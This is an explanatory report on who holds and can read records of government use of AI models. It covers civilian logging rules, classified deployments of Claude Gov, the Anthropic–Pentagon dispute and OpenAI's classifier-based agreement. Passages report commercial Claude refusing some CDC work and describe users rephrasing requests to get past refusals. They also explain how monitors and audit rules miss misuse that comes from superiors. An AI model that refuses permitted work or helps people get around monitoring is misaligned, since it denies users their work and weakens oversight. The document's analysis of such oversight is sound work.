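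An agency's records can become incomplete when it moves from a commercial ChatGPT workspace to the government version, because its conversations transfer but the files users attached do not. A link to a file may still appear in the chat, so a later reviewer might find a request to "summarise the attached list" but not the list itself. OpenAI tells customers to save copies of the files before the transfer.

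According to OpenAI, an agency installs and manages ChatGPT Gov in its own Azure cloud, so the agency holds the chat history.

 

OpenAI says its usage policies still apply to ChatGPT Gov, but the model runs on Microsoft's service. Microsoft's general Azure terms allow its systems and staff to analyse prompts and replies for harmful content and patterns of misuse, and some customers can apply to have this monitoring changed. If the same terms apply in Azure's government cloud, Microsoft is the outsider best placed to notice misuse, and an agency may be able to ask it to reduce its monitoring.

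Agencies can also use OpenAI's models through AWS GovCloud. AWS says the models run on an engine with "zero operator access", which should mean that its operators cannot see the text that passes through it. The agency's own application would then have to keep any record of that text.

### The most capable models bring review back

Amazon made Claude Fable 5.1 available in GovCloud on 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 is one of Anthropic's Covered Models, and AWS (2026) says the extra rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever Amazon or anyone else offers such a model. By default, they require at least 30 days' data retention and automated checks for misuse. A government customer who picks the strongest Claude model in GovCloud could therefore face more outside scrutiny than one who picks an older model there.

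It is unclear how much of this Anthropic's staff can see, both in GovCloud and elsewhere on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) describes the data-sharing setting as sending prompts and replies to Anthropic, where people may review them, but the article was written in June, before Fable reached GovCloud.

The extra scrutiny may not last. Under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, warnings about an agency's use would go to the agency's own staff.

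The Covered Model rules may also conflict with the retention policy of Claude for Government. Anthropic says the rules apply on every platform that offers a Covered Model, including its own applications, but it also says Claude for Government retains no requests. If that service offers a Fable model, the two statements can't both be true unless Anthropic has made an exception. An agency that finds a Fable model in its menu would need to ask which rule applies.

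### What IL5 doesn't settle about GenAI.mil

Contracts and the department's configuration of each product determine whether Google, OpenAI or xAI can read prompts, whether their misuse classifiers run, and how long anyone keeps the text. An IL5 authorisation doesn't determine any of these. ChatGPT Mil may therefore not follow the terms of ChatGPT FedRAMP, despite the similar names, and the three products on the portal may work differently from one another.

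The tools available also affect what records exist. ChatGPT Mil centres on chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT. An official interviewed for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) complained that GenAI.mil had no API access and that they could not build agents or use it inside their inbox. Access may vary, because a department task force was training sailors to build agents in July. For users without agents, the record would be mostly conversations, with few action traces.

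The same official pays for Claude at home and said 20 minutes there could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. A gap that large tempts people to take work home. If they do, the records are held in a personal account under consumer terms, where the developer may be able to review flagged chats but the department's administrators cannot see them.

### The federal logging rules

In August 2021 OMB set government-wide retention periods for computer logs in memorandum M-21-31. For most types of log, agencies had to keep 12 months in active storage, where staff could search them quickly, and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. They also had to give logs to CISA and the FBI on request.

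OMB's 2026 logging memorandum covers the same subjects, including access for those two agencies, so M-21-31 is probably no longer the rule to rely on. Agencies might not keep today's logs for 30 months.

Neither memorandum does much to preserve conversations with an AI model. M-21-31 predates ChatGPT by more than a year and was meant to help investigators trace intruders. The 2026 minimum leaves out prompts and outputs, so an agency could keep a record of every sign-in to Claude for Government and still have no central copy of what anyone asked. Archival law separately determines whether the conversations are federal records that an agency must preserve.

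### What purchasing rules restrict

Federal purchasing rules cover training on agency data more than who can read it. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to bar vendors by contract from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. The restriction applies to both what officials enter and what the model returns.

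The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing deals for the whole government, circulated a draft AI clause in March 2026. The draft would treat prompts and outputs as government data and restrict vendors from using them to improve their models. The draft may change, and the wording in each agency's final contract determines which terms apply.

A ban on training doesn't stop an employee from reading a flagged prompt to investigate misuse, because reading it does not train anything. Government ownership of the data doesn't prevent this either, since an owner can let a vendor inspect its data. An agency could write outside monitoring into the contract or try to exclude it. The agency whose use would be monitored therefore largely decides whether monitoring happens, except where a developer makes review a condition of supplying the model.

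### The CDC's refused prompts

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions the incident because the Pentagon later cited it in its dispute with Anthropic.

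According to the order, after Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government so that the CDC could use the model for its mission. The judge found no evidence in the record that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The order doesn't say how Anthropic became aware. Anthropic's staff may have seen something in usage records, or the CDC or a partner may have complained. The episode is therefore not evidence that Anthropic could read the agency's prompts.

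A developer can also learn about government use when its model refuses a request, because a refusal interrupts work and gives people with a legitimate task a reason to report it. A user with something to hide would be more likely to rephrase the request or try another model. The court describes commercial Claude as having safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, whereas the monitoring in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, cannot intervene.

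### When an agency stops using a model

The government's break with Anthropic raised a practical question about old records. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its government version of Claude on 3 March, and leaders at Homeland Security asked for firewall blocks.

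None of these steps would necessarily delete past conversations. A firewall, for example, stops new requests but doesn't delete files on a laptop. With Claude for Government in its current form, an agency that removed the application and wiped its computers could destroy the history, and Anthropic would have no copy. If an agency left ChatGPT FedRAMP, OpenAI would keep the conversations until someone exported or deleted them.

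### When the user is Congress or a court

In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Carahsoft, the reseller, listed a price of $1 per organisation for civilian agencies, Congress and the judiciary until 30 September 2026. The offer covered only the smaller Haiku and Sonnet models.

A legislature or court that buys its own Claude for Government tenant would keep the conversations on its own computers, and its administrators would control the event feed. OMB's logging rules apply to executive agencies, so Congress and the courts would themselves decide how long to keep the logs and whom to give them to.

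Sharing a tenant or workspace with the executive branch would be riskier. Suppose congressional staff used a model to prepare an investigation of a department. In a shared Claude tenant, an executive official with tenant-wide access could see when the staff signed in, but not their questions. In a shared ChatGPT workspace, the compliance tools might expose the questions too. A committee can avoid this by insisting on a separate account with its own administrators and checking who can access the records before staff use the model.

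## Where do the records go when a model runs on a classified network?

When a model runs on a classified network, government agencies and their contractors hold the records of its use, and anyone else needs an agency's permission to read them. The developer delivers the model and then can't see most of what happens to it, though its use quite possibly produces more records than it would on an unclassified service.

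Claude is the best-documented case, because Anthropic and the government argued about it in open court. American intelligence and defence agencies began using it through Palantir in November 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In March 2025 the Department of War started using Claude Gov, which can analyse documents marked Top Secret. In February 2026 Claude was still the only AI model used in the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The department later planned to move its classified AI work to other developers, so the evidence about Claude may not describe the systems officials use now.

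### From delivery to the first question

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its order of 27 August 2026 that Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor. The delivered model does not change with use, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To change it, the company has to train a replacement. Anthropic could install that replacement only with the approval of the government and the cloud host, Amazon Web Services, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), a repost of a WIRED report.

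Before officials can use a new model, the cloud host and the department test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and human-written answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests. The test prompts are the first usage records. Someone reading them might infer how the department plans to use the model, but Anthropic sees only what the testers choose to send it.

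An integrator then connects the model to the software that officials work in. According to WIRED, the Pentagon has used Claude to analyse data, write memos and help generate battle plans. When an official types a request, the integrator's software typically adds the relevant documents, sends both to the model and displays the answer. Each system that handles the request can keep its own log.

| Record | Likely holder | Who could read it |
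|---|---|---|
| Test prompts and results | Department and cloud host | The testers; Anthropic gets only their feedback |
| Workstation and network audit log | Agency that runs the network | Its security and insider-threat staff |
| Application history, with prompts, documents and replies | Agency or integrator, inside the enclave | Agency administrators, and cleared integrator staff if the agency agrees |
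| Log of calls to the model | Cloud host, with a copy for the account's owner | The account's owner, and cleared host staff if the design lets them |
| Risk scores for prompts | Unclear from the public record | Not Anthropic |
| Database searches | Owner of each database | People cleared for that database |

Anyone who reads any of these records needs a security clearance at least as high as the records' classification. They also need a "need-to-know", an official reason for seeing that particular information, and whoever controls the information decides whether the reason is good enough. Some databases have tighter restrictions than the network they run on, so an investigator with a Top Secret clearance might be able to read an analyst's prompt but not the results of the searches it triggered.

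Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance made the company eligible for classified work but did not by itself let it read the logs. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a separate appeal, states that the company's cleared engineers could access a deployed model only with the department's permission and under its oversight.

### What the court found about Anthropic's view

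The August order describes Claude Gov's monitor as a "limited monitoring safeguard" that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the scores. Unlike the safeguards on commercial Claude, the monitor could not block a request or affect the model's behaviour.

The order doesn't identify who could see the scores. Someone at the department or a contractor may have reviewed the high scores every morning, or they may have gone unread. This matters because a monitor that can't intervene is useful only if somebody reads its output.

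The Northern District of California also found that Anthropic could not view the department's prompts or directly see how the department used the model. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that covered this work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court described the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. If an official had broken it, Anthropic could have learned of the breach only from the department, a contractor, a leak or the news.

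These findings rest on a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut. No independent expert inspected the deployment for the court. Anthropic also had a motive to stress how little access it had, because the government was accusing it of being a potential saboteur.

Even so, the government's silence is strong evidence that Ramasamy was right. Its officials and contractors run the networks, so they were in a good position to know if Anthropic could see prompts or control the model, and they had a strong incentive to say so. One of the two laws that the department used against Anthropic lists data extraction among the risks it covers, so a hidden feed of military prompts would have greatly strengthened the department's case.

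Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a sworn declaration on 17 March that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government later told the court that whether Anthropic had real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its argument.

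Anthropic states in its appeal brief, citing sworn evidence, that after deployment it "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". A probe here is a tool that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a particular behaviour. So the restriction covers automated monitoring as well as staff reading prompts.

### The source who said Anthropic had "visibility"

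Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (February 2026) seems to contradict all this. It cites an unnamed source who said that Anthropic had visibility into both classified and unclassified usage, and was confident that all of it had followed Anthropic's policy and its partners' own compliance policies. The article concerned a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters could not immediately verify, that the military had used Claude through Palantir when American special forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

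Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) includes a similar claim from a source about compliance, but not about visibility. If the sworn evidence is right, it isn't clear how the company could have been so confident.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic got information from its partners. Its spokesperson told Fox News that the company works closely with partners "to ensure compliance". The sworn evidence denies only "direct visibility", not indirect knowledge. Palantir could have told Anthropic which applications used Claude, or assured it that nobody had broken the policy, without showing it any prompts. Feedback from testing, or any engineers the department had admitted, might also have revealed something. The source may also have been wrong, or have exaggerated a point about unclassified services. "Visibility" was Fox's paraphrase rather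 than a quotation, so little can be inferred from that word.

The dispute over the raid also suggests that Anthropic could not see prompts. An official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the operation used its software, which it would hardly have needed to ask if it had access to the logs. The company denied the official's account, and its spokesperson said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that it had not discussed specific operations with the department, or with partners beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Michael later swore that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor. Even on the government's account, then, Anthropic was talking to a contractor rather than examining logs. The Northern District of California noted that the record doesn't show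 whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else.

This second-hand assurance is much weaker than reading the records. The partner has to notice the problem and be willing to report it, even though the department is also its customer. Secrecy rules may stop it from describing what happened to anyone without the right clearance. The distinction it has to apply may also be vague. Scientific American asks whether Claude, working inside Palantir's classified systems, could be picking out persons of interest without anyone at Anthropic being able to tell where analysis ends and targeting begins. The partner could honestly report that all the use was "analysis" when Anthropic would have classified it differently.

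### Isolated installations and classified cloud regions

How much a vendor's staff can learn also depends on how the classified system is built. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that works without any connection to Google or the internet. Microsoft and Amazon run classified cloud regions for Secret and Top Secret data. These are also separate from the public internet, but cleared people working for the vendors help run them.

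When an agency or its contractor runs a model in an isolated installation, no telemetry flows back to the vendor. Updates have to be carried in, and logs leave only if the operator exports them. With Gemini, Google could therefore lose the access to usage records that it would have as both developer and host. One agency could then control every copy of those records, with no 30-day copy at the developer.

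When the vendor's staff work inside a classified region, at least some of the people near the records are not government employees. They might notice that someone had turned logging off, or that one office's use had risen tenfold in a week. Whether they could read the prompts would depend, as on unclassified clouds, on who holds the encryption keys and how the host has built the service. If they saw something alarming, they couldn't simply tell their bosses in Seattle or Redmond, who might lack the clearance or the need-to-know.

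Claude's deployment had features of both arrangements. Amazon, as host, had a continuing role because updates needed its approval. Anthropic had no continuing role unless the department invited its engineers in. Amazon may therefore have been better placed to notice misuse, although Anthropic had written the rules against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and had the strongest interest in knowing whether officials followed them.

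### The rules that fill the logs

OMB's logging rules exempt national security systems, which have demanding rules of their own. Those rules start from SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agencies choose controls from it under an instruction from the CNSS, a committee of national security agencies. That instruction, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), sets minimum standards and lets each agency add more.

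The catalogue's audit controls cover which events a system records, what each entry contains, how long entries are kept, who reviews them and how to protect them from tampering. The controls are mainly about security. Under an older version of one control, reproduced by STIG Viewer, organisations are asked to explain why the events they chose to record can support "after-the-fact investigations of security incidents".

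A 2011 executive order required agencies to set up programmes against insider threats, and White House standards issued in 2012 required them to monitor what users do on classified networks. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, turns these requirements into specific controls, including session audit, which includes recording the content of a user's session and watching it remotely. The document is based on an older edition of the NIST catalogue, so the details may have changed. The Department of Defense's own insider threat programme also monitors users on classified networks.

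ODNI's *Collection and Sharing of Audit Data* (2011), also known as ICS 500-27, requires intelligence agencies' systems to be able to capture keystrokes, screenshots and the full content of applications such as email and chat, and to make "shadow" copies of files. It predates today's chatbots, but a prompt is text typed into an application, so systems that meet the standard could capture prompts even if nobody had turned on the model's own prompt log.

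Suppose the analyst who compiled profiles of 200 citizens did the same work on an intelligence network. The monitoring software could record the request, the list of names and the finished profiles as they appeared on the screen. It wouldn't capture steps the model took by itself on a server, such as searching a travel database, but the databases should have their own logs of these steps. The standard also requires audit data to identify a unique user or system, and covers software acting on a user's behalf. That should help investigators identify the person behind a shared account.

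The standard requires agencies to be able to capture keystrokes and content, but not to do so for everyone all the time. Each agency writes its own procedures for this monitoring in consultation with its lawyers and its civil liberties and privacy officials. The standard applies only to the intelligence community's information systems, including those that handle Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of intelligence with especially tight access rules. A military network that carries only ordinary Secret data could fall outside it.

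Even so, a classified network may well hold a fuller record of an official's conversations with a model than a civilian agency that keeps only the minimum logs OMB requires.

Agencies also have to share some of these records with one another. If an analyst from one agency is on loan to another, both should be able to get the audit data. An agency that detects a possible insider threat must promptly pass the relevant data to the organisations responsible for handling it. ODNI's *Enterprise Audit* sets out a common file format for these exchanges. ODNI lets agencies share only as much data about an identifiable user as the purpose requires. It restricts access to trained staff who need the data for their work and requires agencies to monitor those staff too.

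### Would they catch misuse ordered from above?

Beyond catching spies and leakers, the intelligence standard's stated purposes include revealing deliberate or accidental misuse and supporting "authorized investigations, oversight, and inquiries". Agencies must review their audit data at least once a week. A reviewer who came across the 200 profiles could, in principle, ask why the analyst had made them.

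But the reviewer would have to come across them first, and the standard's list of suspicious events wouldn't help much. The list includes malicious code, unauthorised access, privileged access after hours, disabled auditing, and printing or downloading to local devices. An analyst who compiles the profiles on a superior's orders might do none of these things, instead logging in during working hours, using approved databases and saving the results in an approved folder. If a colleague then printed a few of the profiles to show to an investigator, the printing would count as a suspicious event.

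So the monitoring would be more likely to flag the person exposing the misuse than the people carrying it out. Agencies adopted these rules largely to stop unauthorised disclosures, so this isn't necessarily a design mistake. ODNI defines an insider threat as someone who might use authorised access to harm the security of the United States, for instance through espionage, terrorism or leaks. An official who carries out an improper order can appear to be protecting that security, especially if the order describes the work as a national security task.

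Software that looks for unusual behaviour has a related weakness because it generally compares people with their own past activity or with their colleagues. One analyst who suddenly searched for journalists might stand out, but if a whole office had been doing it for three months, the searches would look normal.

The reviewers also work for the organisation whose leaders gave the order. A reviewer who suspected something might not be cleared to read the document that set out the analyst's legal authority. Reports about an agency's failure to follow the standard go to the intelligence community's chief information officer and its counterintelligence executive, both of whom are in the executive branch.

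The rules do more to preserve evidence of misuse than to alert anyone to it. Agencies must log changes to audit settings and access to audit data, among other events, so an administrator who switched off the logs or searched them for dissenters should leave a trace. The controls in ODNI's overlays include backing up audit data on physically separate systems, giving some users read-only access and requiring two people to authorise certain actions. Together, these make it hard for one person to erase the records unnoticed. They protect less against an agency head who can give orders to both approvers. An agency can also ask for a waiver from the intelligence standard, which the same chief information officer has the power to grant.

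Claude Gov's monitor could have filled part of this gap. Most audit rules respond to how someone uses a computer, but a monitor that scores prompts can respond to what the person asks for. A well-designed one might have given a high score to a request to profile 200 citizens, even though the analyst had every permission the software required. The effect would then have depended on whether the score went to someone free to question the order or to the office that had issued it.

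## Can a contract keep the developer able to see classified use?

A developer that wants to see how officials use its model on a classified network needs the government's permission, and the contract is the obvious place to get it. Anthropic's terms for classified work limited what officials could do with Claude but gave the company no way to check. In a dispute that followed, Anthropic's question about how Claude had been used became evidence against it. OpenAI later announced terms that it says will let it check for itself. Other suppliers accepted "any lawful use" terms, which leave a developer little to enforce.

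### How the dispute unfolded

In July 2025 the Department of War awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one and by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Over the next three months, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary.

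Amodei thought AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and he objected to surveillance because the law had not kept up. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) points out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The analyst with the 200 profiles was doing roughly this, and an "any lawful use" contract might well permit it.

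On 9 January 2026, six days after the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Sometime after the raid, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's part in it. Anthropic has called the inquiry routine, according to Fortune (2026). But Michael said it made him worry that the software might fail during the next operation, and he took the matter to Hegseth. Michael told Pirate Wires that the executive had wanted to know specifically how the military used Claude, and described this as "trying to get classified information".

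Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, noting that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security while the other treated Claude as essential to it.

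On the 27th, soon after President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced the designation. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work the same day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

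### Two rulings that point in opposite directions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of the laws.

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She set aside the designation under that law but accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

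On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the person does not need a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also decided that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on AI regulation.

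Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Under her reading, a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes would not meet that definition.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so both rulings can stand, and Anthropic remains excluded under the broader one. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when Clearinghouse last updated its case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed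 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

### What happens to a vendor that asks

The two courts described the question to Palantir differently. The D.C. Circuit wrote that a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin found the executive's concern unclear from the record and noted that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

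The government would not say in public what the executive asked. Parloff (2026) live-blogged the 30 July hearing before Lin in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. James Harlow, the government's lawyer, told her that the wording of the question was unsuitable for the public record because it concerned active military operations. In Parloff's paraphrase, he added that no company executive had any business questioning how and why the military was using the company's technology. He also said that just being asked the question had worried the prime contractor.

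Anthropic's question about how officials had used its model was only one of the grounds for the designation. The appeals court also relied on Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, and Claude's past refusals of government users' requests. No court has held that a vendor can lose its contracts merely for asking how officials used its model.

Even so, a sensible vendor would now hesitate to ask, because a senior Palantir executive reported Anthropic's inquiry to the Pentagon. A contract could reduce the risk by stating who may ask, whom they may ask and what kind of answer they can expect. Anthropic had prohibitions but apparently no such clause, so it had to find out informally whether anyone had broken them.

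A vendor that collected the evidence itself might face more legal risk. The 2018 Act's definition also covers the risk that someone will "extract data" to "surveil" the use of a product. If motive is irrelevant, those words could describe a developer that copies usage records out of a classified system to check for violations. The Anthropic case wasn't about data extraction, and a vendor could presumably defend an export that the department had approved. But that approval would be the vendor's main protection, and the department could refuse to give it.

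### Is reading the records a kind of veto?

The department has a good argument that a supplier must not hold a veto. The President and the officials he appoints, unlike technology executives, answer to the public for military operations. An operation also can't wait for a company to respond. Michael swore that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but Michael's example shows how a policy with exceptions can become an approval process.

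The appeals court took this danger seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a mission-critical vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer was writing for a think tank whose senior fellow had backed the department in court. People with military experience are divided, though, since groups of former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic.

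In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepts much of the principle, saying that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that his two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

These are much stronger reasons to deny a vendor the power to stop an operation than to keep it from reading records afterwards. The monitor on Claude Gov could not block anything, and the department could have let a few cleared Anthropic employees read the highest-scoring prompts a month later without putting any mission at risk.

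Harlow answered that the two are connected. He argued that a company that questions a use is forming a "corporate moral judgment" and may build it into a future version of the model. The majority made the related point that Anthropic shapes Claude anew in each version, and that the department can't make do with old models "trapped in amber". A developer that learned about a use it disliked could therefore train the next model to refuse it.

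A developer that could see classified use might train later models to refuse some of it, but this would add only a little to its influence. The department tests each new model before accepting it, and can keep the old one or buy another company's. A developer can also train a model to refuse a use without seeing any prompts. Anthropic, for example, publishes the principles that it trains Claude to follow, and could add to them in response to a newspaper article.

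Secrecy is a better reason for refusing the developer access. Each additional person who reads military prompts could leak them, and prompts about one operation could reveal a great deal about the next. This is a reason to have few readers and vet them well, which is roughly what OpenAI says it has arranged.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and expanded on 2 March, sets out three red lines: the department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. To protect these limits, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety system there, and keeps security-cleared staff "in the loop". It says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody has crossed the red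 lines, partly by running and updating classifiers.

The company argues that other developers relied mainly on usage policies for national security work, whereas it has several layers of protection. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, because Anthropic had two firm prohibitions and had to trust the department to obey them. A classifier in the same cloud as the model could examine each request as it arrives, and a company that can update the classifier can respond when it learns of new kinds of misuse.

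How much OpenAI can see is much harder to establish. The contract clauses OpenAI has published only set limits on use. It describes the classifiers and cleared staff in its own words and has not published a clause that guarantees access for either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the department could cut off OpenAI's alerts without breaking the agreement.

A classifier has to process text to rate it, so OpenAI's software presumably processes classified prompts, replies or both, though employees may not read them. OpenAI has not explained who receives an alert, whether the classifiers can block a request, or whether they examine the steps an agent takes as well as what the user types.

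The role of the cleared staff is just as unclear. OpenAI promises engineers who will work alongside the government, with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". That could mean the researchers review flagged prompts every day, or that they advise on the next version. OpenAI also says they will "help improve systems over time", which fits the second reading. An engineer who helps a military office build an application would learn something about how the office uses it, but mainly what the office chose to show.

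OpenAI doesn't mention storing usage records or taking them out of the classified cloud. Its cleared employees would face the same secrecy rules as a cloud host's cleared employees, so even a monthly count of alerts might need the department's approval before OpenAI could take it out. "Independently verify" may therefore mean that only a handful of OpenAI employees know whether the department has complied with the contract, and that the executives who would decide how to respond to a breach are not among them.

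It is also unclear where those employees could report a violation. They could presumably raise it with the officials they work with, but those officials might be responsible for it. OpenAI has not published any agreed route to someone more independent, so reporting to anyone else would depend on whistleblower law.

### The wording of OpenAI's limits

People can report a breach only if they can recognise one. The clauses of 28 February allow use for "all lawful purposes". They rule out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and they prohibit "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that Hegseth can rewrite department policy himself, and that the word "unconstrained" leaves room for surveillance with a few constraints.

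OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the directive on testing autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, but gives no date for the department policy in the clause on human control or for the directives that govern intelligence work. Unpublished parts of the contract may tie those to today's versions too.

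The language added on 2 March is much stronger. It prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with personal information the government has bought. If the analyst with the 200 profiles worked at a military command, the prohibition would seem to apply, and a classifier might well flag a request that combined a list of names with location data. But the department could point to the clause's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", and argue that the contract permits surveillance that the law permits. The prompt alone probably wouldn't be enough to settle that argument.

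OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. That keeps its models away from some of the agencies best equipped for mass surveillance. If those agencies use another company's model, OpenAI's safety system does not apply to that use.

### "Safety theater"

In a memo to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, which later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department were saying as "just straight up lies". On 5 March he apologised for the tone, saying he had written the memo within hours of the government's announcements and that it didn't reflect his considered views. He also had a stake in the matter, as the head of a rival company that had just lost the business.

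The charge seems too strong for some kinds of misuse and about right for others. If one analyst was using the model to stalk a former partner, the officials who received an alert would have good reason to act on it. If the analyst's superiors had ordered the 200 profiles and also received the alerts, the system would achieve very little. OpenAI's published terms are compatible with either arrangement, so outsiders can't verify Amodei's verdict or OpenAI's claim that mass surveillance "cannot happen."

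The department's position is also puzzling. It excluded Anthropic partly because it feared the company would interfere with a running model, which Anthropic had no means of doing. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over a safety system that it runs and updates while officials are using the model. As described, that gives OpenAI more power over a live deployment than Anthropic had. The department may trust OpenAI not to use that power, or the system may be unable to interrupt military work. If it can't, it is closer to Claude Gov's monitor than OpenAI's description suggests.

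If OpenAI enforced its limits, the September ruling could count against it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, notes that the majority took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". A classifier that blocked an official's request would fit that definition fairly well. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violates the terms. But Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. A company that discovered a violation would know of that risk when deciding how to respond.

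### Suppliers with fewer limits

xAI quickly agreed that Grok would have no restrictions, according to Lawfare. Press reports in April 2026 described a classified agreement with Google that allows any lawful government purpose. It reportedly states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's "full discretion".

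In May the department announced similar lawful-use agreements with a wider group of AI and cloud companies for work on classified networks. The published terms of these deals do not appear to give the developer a right to read usage records.

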